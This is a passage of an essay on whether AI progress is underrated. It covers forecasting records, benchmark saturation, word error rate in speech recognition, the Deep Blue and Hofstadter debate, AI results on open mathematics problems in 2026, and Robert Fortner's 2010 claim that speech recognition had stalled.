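# Whether AI progress is underrated: the moving-goalposts argument and the record of speech technology

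## The dispute, and how speech recognition is scored

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how to judge its progress. The field's defenders often say that this progress is underrated. They say critics name a test of machine ability, then replace it with a harder one once a machine passes, a practice commonly called moving the goalposts. A closely related idea is the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Critics answer that many of the early tests were poor, and that a machine could pass them without having the ability being tested.

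"AI progress is underrated" can mean that capabilities grew faster than people forecast, that people give existing systems too little credit, or that somebody raised the standard of success after a system had met it. People arguing about the subject often shift from one claim to another. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true when another is false. For example, a speech recogniser might beat every forecast while its vendor still overpraises it. It also matters whose opinion is meant, because the public, AI's critics and AI researchers hold different opinions, and one group may underrate a system that another overrates.

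### What would count as evidence

Testing the claim about forecasts requires dated predictions with known outcomes. A 2022 tournament provides some. Its 169 participants included experts in the subjects being forecast and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, four of the AI questions have since resolved. Three were about scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and one asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had given these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups also expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, so general caution about technology doesn't explain their error on AI.

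Other forecasters were more accurate, or erred in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined forecasts from 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for a test of very hard mathematics was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high for a programming test (88% against 80.9%) and much too low for a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measured progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace they predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares such records and concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated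 progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

The answer depends on whose forecast one uses, and a group's position can change. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted slower progress than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by spring 2026 superforecasters were predicting faster progress than experts. Asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

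A revised forecast is weaker evidence than a resolved one. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a series of surveys in which AI researchers' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 survey. The researchers evidently came to think their earlier dates were too late, but nobody can yet check whether the newer date is more accurate.

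To show that people give existing systems too little credit, we have to compare what a specific group believes with what the systems do in use. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) distinguishes overclaiming from underclaiming. Overclaiming is exaggerating what new tools can do, and vendors are especially prone to it. Underclaiming is playing the tools down, for instance by dwelling on failures with inputs designed to cause them while ignoring acceptable results on ordinary inputs.

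Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that overclaiming is now the larger problem and that benchmark scores contribute to it. The evaluation group METR publishes a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from that measure with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the models managed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after Naam's correction for unsolvable tasks and faulty tools) and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam's argument and Todd's are largely compatible, because forecasters can underestimate a test score even when that score overstates what a system does at work.

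The goalposts claim is harder to establish because it requires a record of the standard before and after, with the machine held fixed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, came close to this with data from the website Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed language models, and vote for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The study used 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise also appeared when Chen and colleagues followed the same voter over time, and it remained after they controlled for the language and difficulty of the requests. Voters' sense of which model was better did not drift in 2024. Across the whole site, the share of "both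 are bad" votes rose only from 19.4% to 20.6%, although the average model at the end would be expected to score about 78% against the average model at the start.

That is good evidence that standards rise, but not that they rise unfairly, since someone who has used a better product has a reason to want more from the old one. These voters also weren't critics who had announced a test and then withdrawn it. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* defends critics who did, arguing that solving part of a problem exposes parts that nobody had noticed. For example, a car that drives itself well in ordinary traffic still has to cope with a street that emergency crews have closed. An accusation of moving the goalposts therefore also needs evidence that the old test measured the ability people thought it measured.

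### Why speech is a good place to look

Most disputes about AI are hard to settle because abilities such as reasoning or understanding have no agreed test. Progress in speech technology is easier to judge. A speech recognition system takes a recording and produces the words spoken in it, and a speech synthesis system turns text into speech. Both tasks are easy to state, and most people do them well without special training. The published scores go back to the 1980s, long enough to compare what people said about the technology with what it later did.

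Recognition also has the advantage of something close to a right answer, since two careful people transcribing the same clear recording will write nearly the same words. Synthesis has no single correct output, so researchers mostly ask listeners to rate the voice and report the average rating, called the mean opinion score (MOS).

### Benchmarks, baselines and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed task with a fixed set of examples and a scoring rule, used for comparing systems. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this with the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine, so the outcome depends heavily on the judge. Researchers score a system on a set of examples called the test set. It should not overlap with the training data, the examples the system learned from, for the same reason that students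 should not see an exam in advance.

Even with no overlap, a test set that closely resembles the training data will make a system look more accurate than it is. *The right boot of the warner of the baron* (2019), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, demonstrated this with DeepSpeech, Mozilla's recogniser at the time. On a clean reading of the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, DeepSpeech got five of 70 words wrong, or 7.1%. A little echo and clipping raised the error rate to 27.1%, and adding white noise raised it to 68.6%, though a person could still follow the passage. According to the post, training on noisy recordings would have helped, but mainly with noise of a similar kind.

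A human baseline is the score that people get on a benchmark under a stated procedure. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine, and testing a broad sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. In speech recognition, the procedure affects the standard that the machine must meet, because a hurried transcriber and a patient one produce noticeably different error rates on the same recording.

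A machine reaches human parity when it equals or beats the human baseline. Ian Beaver's *Is AI at human parity yet?* (2022) adds the qualifier "in the tested corpus", where a corpus is a collection of recordings or texts. Readers could easily have taken the much-publicised parity claims of 2016 and 2017 to cover speech in general.

Parity differs from saturation, the state of a benchmark on which scores lie so near the limit that it no longer separates systems. Two systems can both beat the human baseline and still be far apart, in which case the benchmark remains useful. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the idea into a number. They take the gap between the best score and the fifth-best, and divide it by the standard error of that gap, meaning the amount by which chance alone would typically shift it. If the result is R, their saturation index is

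exp(−R²)

which approaches 1 as the leading systems become indistinguishable. In computing the standard error they replace the number of test items by its square root, so that very large test sets do not dominate. Take a test of 10,000 questions on which the best system scores 95% and the fifth-best 94%. The standard error of the gap is then about 3.2 points, R is 0.31, and the index is 0.91. If the fifth-best scored 85% instead, the index would fall below 0.01.

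Of the 60 language-model benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high. They acknowledge that five equally bad systems would also produce a high value. They call this case stagnation, and reserve the term saturation for scores that are also close to the benchmark's ceiling. The distinction matters to the goalposts charge because researchers who retire a saturated test may simply need one that can still tell systems apart, and retiring it doesn't diminish the achievement of the systems that passed.

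### Word error rate

The standard score for speech recognition is the word error rate (WER). A person first writes out what the speaker said, and this becomes the reference transcript. A program then lines up the system's output with the reference and counts the errors:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words in the reference. Suppose the speaker says "it is hard to recognize speech" and the system writes "it is hard to wreck a nice beach".

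| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | it | is | hard | to | recognize | – | – | speech |
| Output | it | is | hard | to | wreck | a | nice | beach |
| Error | | | | | S | I | I | S |

The output has two substitutions, two insertions and no deletions. The reference has six words, so WER is 4/6, or 67%.

The program looks for the alignment with the fewest edits, and that number of edits is called the Levenshtein distance. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) points out that the same minimum can be split between kinds of error in more than one way. If "nice beach" comes out as "a nice", one can count two substitutions, or one insertion and one deletion, and the WER is the same.

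WER can exceed 100%, so it is not a percentage of words wrong in the ordinary sense. If someone says "no" and the system writes "I don't know", the output contains one substitution and two insertions. The reference has only one word, so the WER is 300%.

The formula also doesn't define what counts as the same word. *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (2025) describes a system that writes "um" where the reference has "umm", which counts as a full error unless the text is tidied first. Most public comparisons tidy it by removing capitals and punctuation and converting numbers to a common form. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices matter for dictation. They ran eleven current systems, two of them in an additional mode, on English messages that one person read aloud. In a quiet room, WER ranged from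 3.9% to 13.6%. When they also counted mistakes in capitals and punctuation, the range became 8.8% to 22.8%.

The score also depends on which reference transcript is used. The reader in that study sometimes departed from the script, and the script differed from the words actually spoken by 4.2%, more than the gap between many of the systems. A recogniser that writes down every false start will score better against a transcript of the spoken words than against the script.

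An average can also hide large differences. On the quiet recordings, Zoom's system had a WER of 7.4% and one of OpenAI's had 7.3%. On whispered speech, the figures were 34.7% and 8.8%, mostly because Zoom's system left words out. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 16 whispered messages, but Mansoor and colleagues estimate that it is at least about 10 points.

The best-known weakness of WER is that it counts all word errors equally, so missing a name is no worse than missing an "uh". Language Log's *Canoe schemata nama gary anaconda* (2019) discusses an automatic transcript of a lecture in which the speaker paid tribute to a thesis advisor, Nat Durlach. The transcript had an excellent WER of 4.9%, but it rendered the advisor's name as "NAT direct". Beaver argues that a system with a WER of 1% fails its user if the errors fall on the words the task depends on, while one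 with a WER of 15% may work perfectly well if its errors fall on words like "a" or if later software corrects them. A falling WER can therefore overstate or understate the gain to users, depending on the application.

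## Chess, and the charge that critics redefine intelligence

Chess is easier to score than transcription, because a player wins, draws or loses. For much of the twentieth century, many people assumed that only a thinking machine could play chess at the highest level. After a computer beat the world champion in 1997, people commonly concluded that chess must need less thought than they had supposed. Defenders of AI often cite this reaction as an example of critics moving the goalposts.

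### Hofstadter's prediction and Deep Blue

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter stated the older view in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. A program might one day beat anyone at chess, he wrote, but it would have general intelligence and moods like a person's. It might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to step outside a task and look at it as a whole, and that nobody could confine a program with this ability to a single game. He presented the prediction as a personal opinion that he might revise as AI developed.

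IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won without any such ability. A program of its type lists the moves it could make, the opponent's possible replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on for a number of turns. It scores each position at the end of these sequences, based on factors such as the pieces left on the board and the safety of the kings. It then works backwards, assuming each side will choose its best move, and plays the move that leads to the highest score. It can skip much of this work, because once one reply shows a move to be worse than an alternative, the other replies to that move don't matter. Time reported that Deep Blue's 512 processors reviewed 200 million positions a second.

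Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat an earlier version of the machine in February 1996 after losing the first game. In May 1997 he lost to the improved version by 3.5 points to 2.5. According to Chabris in *Brave New Chess World*, it was the first match Kasparov had ever lost, though his title was not at stake.

Even the 1996 match persuaded some readers that Hofstadter had been wrong. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that Deep Blue knew "astonishingly little about chess". It could produce extremely good moves, but it could not define checkmate or determine whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right at a deeper level, because Kasparov won that match by stepping back from the game, working out where the machine was weak and playing to those weaknesses, which is the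 kind of abstraction Hofstadter had in mind. A machine without that ability won the following year. Davis had allowed for this, but held that the ability to abstract would still make a reasoner far more adaptable.

Hofstadter changed his view of chess before Kasparov lost a match. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report on the 1996 contest, quotes him: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, since a machine can play chess without deep thought, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. His book had grouped chess with arts such as music and literature, but he now said that music and literature needed an emotional depth that chess lacked. He said he would find it terrible if a computer produced either at an artistic level.

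In a 2007 interview he admitted that he would not have predicted the champion's defeat by such an ordinary program. Later he seemed to lose interest in the result. In a profile excerpted by Longreads, *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he said that we learn nothing about how people play chess from Deep Blue's good play.

### The AI effect

Hofstadter had already described the pattern that his change of mind seems to follow. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he wrote that once somebody has programmed a mental function, people soon stop regarding it as an essential part of real thinking. He credited the idea to the computer scientist Larry Tesler and called it Tesler's Theorem: AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Tesler later wrote in his *CV* that his actual words, around 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

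Hofstadter's wording is about what people call AI, while Tesler's is about human self-regard. Tesler explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and so conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

Work can stop being called "AI" even if critics play no part. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a reference article on the history of the term, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) describes periods when funders lost faith in the field. Researchers on practical problems such as speech and image processing kept working during these periods, often without using the name. The public may therefore not have counted some of their successes as AI, because the researchers preferred to call their work something else.

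In *Machines Who Think*, a history of the field also published in 1979, Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who responded to each new ability, such as playing good checkers, by saying it wasn't thinking. In 2002 Rodney Brooks, then head of MIT's AI laboratory, told Wired magazine that each time researchers work out a piece of intelligence, it stops seeming magical and people call it just a computation.

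Tesler, McCorduck and Brooks all worked in AI or knew the people who did, and none of them based these remarks on a count of cases. The remarks are good evidence that people in the field felt unfairly treated, but much weaker evidence of how often critics withdrew a test after a machine had passed it.

### The argument step by step

The charge against the critics has three premises and a conclusion:

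1. Critics said that a machine able to do a certain task would be intelligent.
2. A machine did the task.
3. The same critics then denied that the task showed intelligence, and named a harder one.
4. Therefore the critics are biased against machines.

The argument works only if the same people proposed the task and later rejected it. Hofstadter did both, but several others whom the Times consulted about Deep Blue did not.

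The philosopher John Searle called chess mathematically trivial, because the players can see everything and each position has a best move. He thought a machine that plays it better than people is no more important than a pocket calculator that adds better than people. But Searle had not proposed chess as a test of intelligence. He held that human intelligence requires consciousness, and he had argued for years that running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

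Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The prediction was off by about 30 years, but Simon kept his standard and said that what Deep Blue did was thinking. He did revise his idea of how machines would win. He had expected them to pick out the promising moves, as people do, and had not foreseen how much they would rely on brute calculation.

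Kasparov was more generous than many academics. He wrote in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that he had his first glimpse of artificial intelligence when the machine gave up a pawn in the first game of their 1996 match. If we treat all these people as a single critic, that critic seems to move the goalposts whenever a machine passes one person's test but not another's.

Whether critics have redefined intelligence also depends on what they took passing the test to prove. A critic can offer a task as *sufficient* for intelligence, meaning that anything able to do it is intelligent, or only as *necessary*, meaning that anything unable to do it is not. A critic who says that an intelligent machine would at least have to play chess can consistently ask for conversation as well, because a chess program removes only one objection.

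Hofstadter had made the stronger claim that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. After Deep Blue won, he had to accept either that it had general intelligence or that he had been wrong about chess. Only the second was believable, because Deep Blue couldn't discuss the game it had just won, let alone poetry.

We can state the same point in terms of evidence. A win supports the idea that the winner has general intelligence to the extent that this ratio is large:

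P(win | general intelligence) / P(win | no general intelligence)

Suppose that in 1979 someone thought a program with general intelligence had a 50% chance of becoming good enough to beat the champion, and a program without it had a 1% chance. A win would then be strong evidence of general intelligence, because it would be 50 times as likely for a program that had it. The person later learns that fast search is enough and raises the 1% to 50%. A win is now equally likely with or without general intelligence, so it is no evidence either way. The person has changed a belief about chess but still means the same thing by "intelligence".

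The ratio can also differ between people and machines. No person can examine 200 million positions a second, so a person who plays like Kasparov must be doing something else, which may well involve deep thought. Hofstadter was therefore consistent when he stopped treating chess as a sign of thought in computers but still called Kasparov a thinker. The same caution applies to any exam designed for people, because the examiners chose the questions with human shortcuts in mind.

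### Telling a fair revision from an evasion

The best reply to the goalposts charge is that solving chess taught people something about chess. But critics can abuse this reply, as the AI researcher Drew McDermott explained in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) in the month Kasparov lost. Many commentators were saying that Deep Blue had no intelligence because it only searched "blindly" through sequences of moves. McDermott answered that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. The brain's neurons carry out huge numbers of tiny operations, none of which shows any intelligence in isolation.

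McDermott asked the reader to suppose that a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. We call this insight because the player is unaware of the comparing, and the right position seems to come from nowhere. If we saw a computer checking the same positions one by one, we would think it mechanical. He made the same point about speech recognition systems, which then relied on a statistical method called hidden Markov models. He thought it would be silly to conclude that people don't use the method just because they have never heard of it. Like Hofstadter, McDermott compared Deep Blue to flight, but he drew the opposite lesson, that an aeroplane really does fly although it doesn't flap its wings.

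McDermott still thought Deep Blue was at most a "little bit" intelligent, because it was so narrow. It couldn't recognise a chess piece or pick one up. This objection is better than the one about blind search because it concerns what the machine can do. If having a known mechanism disqualified a machine, no machine that people understood could count as intelligent, and Brooks would be right that people stop counting a thing as intelligent because they understand it.

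McDermott's distinction suggests that critics can fairly revise a test of intelligence if they name an ability the old test was meant to detect and show that the machine passed without it. The revision is an evasion if their only reason is that a machine passed, or that we know how it did so. Critics should also admit that the old prediction failed and say beforehand what would count as success on the new test, so that others can tell whether the new standard is any firmer than the old one.

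Hofstadter did well on chess by this criterion. He had expected chess to require general intelligence, the machine plainly lacked it, and he said openly that he had been wrong. His replacement test was weaker because he gave no way of deciding when a computer's music had reached an artistic level, although his remark that this would be terrible suggests that he would have taken it seriously. Nothing a machine does could satisfy Searle's requirement of consciousness, so he never had to change his position, but for the same reason his view doesn't help measure progress. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked in the same Times report what the "new arbitrary measure" would be, without making any claim about what such tests prove. He suggested filling in a tax form or playing the board game go. A program beat one of the world's best go players in 2016.

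Critics can also revise a test of intelligence before any machine has passed it. Bender writes that in 1950, when Alan Turing proposed his conversation test, a computer that could chat convincingly about anything would have seemed very good evidence of thinking. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by following simple rules. If the user complained that ELIZA hated them, it asked what made them think so, and if a message contained the word "everybody", it asked whom in particular they had in mind. ELIZA was far from passing Turing's test, but it could keep up one side of a conversation with almost no knowledge of the world. People learned from this plainly unintelligent program that conversation is easier to imitate than Turing's readers would have expected.

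Critics can be right that a test was poor and still have underestimated how soon a machine would pass it. After the 1996 match, McDermott told his students that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players, and he was wrong within about 15 months. He acknowledged this in the opening lines of his article, then explained why he thought Deep Blue was not intelligent.

### Whether "AI" names one thing

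Bender's objection applies to both sides. She argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People apply the term to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products and generate text. She regards it as a marketing term from the start, chosen for a 1950s grant proposal to group together a mix of research problems. Defining it by comparison with people is also difficult, because a system might count as AI if it does something that only people could do before, or only if it can do anything that people can do, and these are very different standards.

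If Bender is right, a list of passed tests doesn't show that a single thing is progressing. Deep Blue's victory was not a step towards machine translation, and a critic who is impressed by one but not the other has not changed any standard. The chess case supports her, because Deep Blue was built for one game and its success was very little guide to what other programs would soon do. Her objection also undoes the complaint that something is "not real AI", because that complaint depends on an agreed meaning of "AI" just as much as the boast that something is AI.

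Her objection has less force against a claim about one technology, because someone can say that recognisers improved faster than forecasters expected without deciding whether recognisers are AI. The objection is also harder to apply to recent language models. Bender says that the systems people group together as AI are separate and built for different purposes, but a single model such as Anthropic's Claude now holds conversations, writes software and works on research mathematics. Her reply is that people infer abilities such as "reasoning" from scores on a limited set of test questions, when the system may be doing something else. That is a serious objection to many particular claims, but it concerns the quality of the tests. Someone could accept it fully and still think that one system does many jobs.

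### What people do when they read about AI

Nobody chose Hofstadter, Searle and the rest as a representative sample, so we can't infer from their reactions how people in general respond. But psychologists can test Tesler's version of the AI effect. If it is right, people who hear that machines have become more capable should move their idea of humanity towards whatever machines still lack.

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested this in *The AI Effect* (2023). They found that people who had learned about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. Facts about what computers can do give little information about what makes someone human, so the change looks more like a defence of human uniqueness than a response to evidence. It could also have a milder cause, since reading about machines may simply remind people how they differ from them.

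Either way, the finding supports only part of the goalposts charge. The participants were rating human attributes, and they had not proposed a test for machines and then withdrawn it. Someone can decide that morality matters more than calculation to being human and still give a chess computer full credit for its chess. The Chatbot Arena voters described earlier come closer to the charge, because they judged unchanged machines more harshly over time, but they had an excuse, because they had used better ones.

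### Counterexamples and proofs in 2026

Mathematics provided a new case in 2026, when AI began to settle famous open problems. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that a Claude model had helped him disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, held that certain functions built from polynomials all have inverses of the same kind, meaning functions that undo them. A single function without such an inverse is enough to disprove it.

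The mathematician Andrew Blumberg called the result a significant achievement for AI, but exactly the kind of thing he would expect a machine to do, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*. He said that there are a great many polynomials, and that checking them is hard for people but easy for machines. Contrasting it with a proof, he said the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing".

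Blumberg's reply has the form of a fair revision, since it describes a way to solve a famous problem without much mathematical understanding. It also suggests a general, testable theory. If AI succeeds in mathematics mainly because it is good at finding counterexamples, counterexamples should make up an unusually large share of its results.

In August, the Fields Medal winner Timothy Gowers (2026) considered this theory in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* He noted that language models could also prove difficult statements. Even so, almost all of the most famous problems they had solved by then were settled by counterexamples. Besides the Jacobian conjecture, his examples were a conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, a major question in group theory, and another about colouring the links of a network.

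Gowers also showed that "counterexample" is hard to define. The obvious definition is an object that breaks a rule of the form "everything of this type has this property". Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is some number N beyond which every odd number is the sum of three primes. N breaks the rule "beyond every number there is an odd number that is not the sum of three primes", so by the obvious definition Vinogradov found a counterexample. No mathematician would describe his work that way, because the difficulty lay in showing that large odd numbers are sums of three primes, and N was an afterthought. Gowers concluded that one has to judge which part of a statement the mathematician is really working on. Two people who sort the same results could therefore arrive at somewhat different counts.

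In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spaced. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that until then people could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only those famous problems that happened to suit it. People had named this problem in advance as a warning sign more often than any other, and a week earlier forecasters still didn't expect a solution until 2035. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that such problems were prized partly because they seemed to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge, who found the proof with Claude, says that he started them on combining two quite different ideas before Claude far outpaced him near the end.

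Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, which reports Tao's remark, raises a different doubt, that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Like McDermott's complaint about Deep Blue, this doubt is fair because it names an ability that anyone can test and doesn't diminish the proof.

A single proof, however famous, can't show what AI is *mainly* good at. In December, djbinder (2026) checked the theory in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* by counting how many prominent open problems had been solved. The analysis ranked problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, so the selection didn't depend on how impressive the AI result was. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been solved in the previous six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in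 any one year was four.

To address the question about counterexamples, djbinder compared AI and human results on the top 300 problems. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and about a quarter of the human results from the past decade, whereas the theory predicts a higher share for AI. Gowers had accurately described a handful of famous early results, but the pattern did not hold across the larger number that djbinder counted.

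An earlier count gave almost the same result. In October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. The papers contain full solutions to 63% of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27%. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) classify 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, as counterexamples. The two counts probably share some problems, so they are not fully independent. But OpenAI's list was much longer than the list of famous problems, and its low share of counterexamples suggests that djbinder's result doesn't depend on looking only at the best-known questions.

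To measure directly whether AI is better at refuting conjectures than at proving them, we would need its success rates on false conjectures and on true ones. Neither count provides these, because nobody knows which of the unsolved conjectures are false. If only a tenth of the open conjectures were false and a fifth of the solutions were counterexamples, AI would be more than twice as likely to settle a false conjecture as a true one. Comparing AI with human mathematicians reduces this problem, because they were working on many of the same questions. But some of the problem remains, because they started decades before AI and may already have found the easier counterexamples.

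## The 2010 claim that speech recognition had stopped improving

In May 2010 the writer Robert Fortner used official error rates to argue that progress in speech recognition had ended in 2001. Within about two years, a new way of modelling speech sounds cut those error rates sharply. Fortner was wrong partly because the record of official test results is easy to misread.

### Tests that got harder on purpose

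From the late 1980s, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tested speech recognisers for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which funded much of the work. NIST gave every laboratory the same recordings and scored all the transcripts the same way.

In the early task, people read sentences aloud from a database described in Pallett (1989), *Benchmark tests for DARPA resource management database performance evaluations*. Its vocabulary was only about 1,000 words, which made recognition easier because there were fewer words to confuse. By 1992 DARPA's laboratories had spent several years on this task and on spoken requests for flight information, and Pallett (1992), in *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results*, reported plans for a larger collection based on the Wall Street Journal. Later tests used vocabularies of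 5,000 to more than 20,000 words. DARPA then turned to radio and television news, which includes music, background noise and unscripted talk. Its researchers also worked on telephone conversations and, from 2002, on meetings.

The table below gives some of the lowest error rates. The figure for newspaper sentences comes from an experiment on a 1992 test set, which Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* described in 2013. The two later figures for news come from *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998). The telephone figures come from a 2000 Mississippi State University slide, and the meeting figures come from *The Rich Transcription 2007 Meeting Recognition Evaluation* (Fiscus, Ajot and Garofolo, 2007).

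| Task | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Newspaper sentences read aloud, 5,000-word vocabulary | 5.1% |
| Broadcast news | 27% in a 1995 pilot, 16.2% in 1997, 13.5% in 1998 |
| Telephone conversations | from 100% to 30% in six years |
| Meetings, recorded with distant microphones | 40.6% to 49.8% in 2007, depending on the type of meeting |

The error rate fell quickly on news and telephone calls, but the lowest error rate on meetings in 2007 was three times the lowest on news in 1998, because people in a meeting sit far from the microphone and talk over one another. Someone who looked only at the newest task would have concluded that recognisers were getting worse.

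The sponsors moved on before machines matched people. According to Fiscus and colleagues, researchers turned to meetings because the best error rates on broadcast news had come down to nearly six times the human rate. Uncertainty in the reference transcript becomes a problem well before machines catch up. Suppose careful transcribers disagree about 2% of the words. This hardly matters when a recogniser has a WER of 40%, but it could account for a fifth of the errors when the WER is 10%. To keep the scores meaningful, NIST would have needed bigger test sets or very carefully checked transcripts, and both are expensive.

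The researchers set the harder standard for themselves, before any machine had reached human accuracy on the old one. This differs from the behaviour that AI's defenders complain about. But the chart they produced has many separate lines, which start and stop at different times. Harper (2011), in *Babel*, reproduced a May 2009 version with lines for read speech, flight enquiries, broadcast news and several collections of telephone calls. The chart also marks the range of human transcription error, 2% to 4%.

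### Fortner's argument

*Rest in Peas* (Fortner, 2010) centers on one line from the NIST chart, for the Switchboard telephone calls. Fortner gave the results as accuracy, so a WER of 20% became an accuracy of 80%. In his account, accuracy rose steeply in the 1990s and stopped rising at about 80% in 2001. People get as many as 98% of words right, so the machines made ten times as many errors. More data and computing power no longer helped, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found no change when they checked in 2006.

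Fortner blamed the method, in which recognisers chose the most likely words, relying heavily on how often words appear together in large collections of text. "Serve as the inspiration" is ten times as common as the similar-sounding "serve as the installation", so when the audio is unclear, a recogniser picks the first. Fortner wrote that this method dated from the 1950s and 1960s, and that later progress came mainly from faster computers and more text. By 2006 Google had published a collection of a trillion words, but even that covers only a tiny part of what people might say. The method also tends to fail on the words that matter most, because the word that carries a sentence's meaning is often rare, and the recogniser replaces it with a more common one.

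Fortner reported that attempts to fill the gap with knowledge of grammar and meaning had also stalled. Programs that analyzed the grammar of sentences were right about 80% of the time on ordinary text. Microsoft's MindNet was designed to identify the meanings of words by tracing links between dictionary definitions. Given "The driver struck the ball", it linked "driver" to "ball" through golf and interpreted the driver as a club, although the sentence could also describe a motorist crashing into a party. Microsoft shelved the project in 2005.

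By then, Fortner wrote, DARPA had moved its money elsewhere and NIST had stopped testing recognisers on conversation. Nobody in Microsoft's speech group was still aiming for human-level accuracy. He concluded that the approach of the previous two decades had reached a dead end. It now seemed that researchers would need artificial intelligence before they could solve speech recognition, though people had once expected speech recognition to lead to artificial intelligence.

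For support, he quoted leading speech researchers who had written that nobody could collect separate data for every type of speech. The quotation is accurate, but its context is more hopeful than he suggested. Baker, Deng, Glass and colleagues (2009) made the remark in *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1*, while proposing research on systems that could learn from a few examples, as people do. This was one of six programmes that they called ambitious but achievable within three to five years. They also wrote that adding training data relevant to the task consistently improved accuracy and was the simplest and best way to improve a recogniser.

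Baker and colleagues confirmed some of Fortner's criticisms. They said that accuracy often dropped significantly even when recordings differed only slightly from those used in development. They also reported that recognisers tended to replace important words with common ones that sounded similar, and to do so with too much confidence. A statistical method from the early 1970s still dominated the field.

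### The replies

Readers challenged the essay within days. The economist Arnold Kling discussed it on Econlib (2010), where the commenter Mark Bahner pointed out that the Switchboard line ended in 2002. The line therefore couldn't show much of a plateau since 2001. Bahner added that another line for conversational speech on the same chart continued to 2004 and showed further improvement. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists tests of recognisers on English telephone conversations until October 2004 and on meetings until 2009, whereas Fortner had given 2002 as the last year of tests on conversation.

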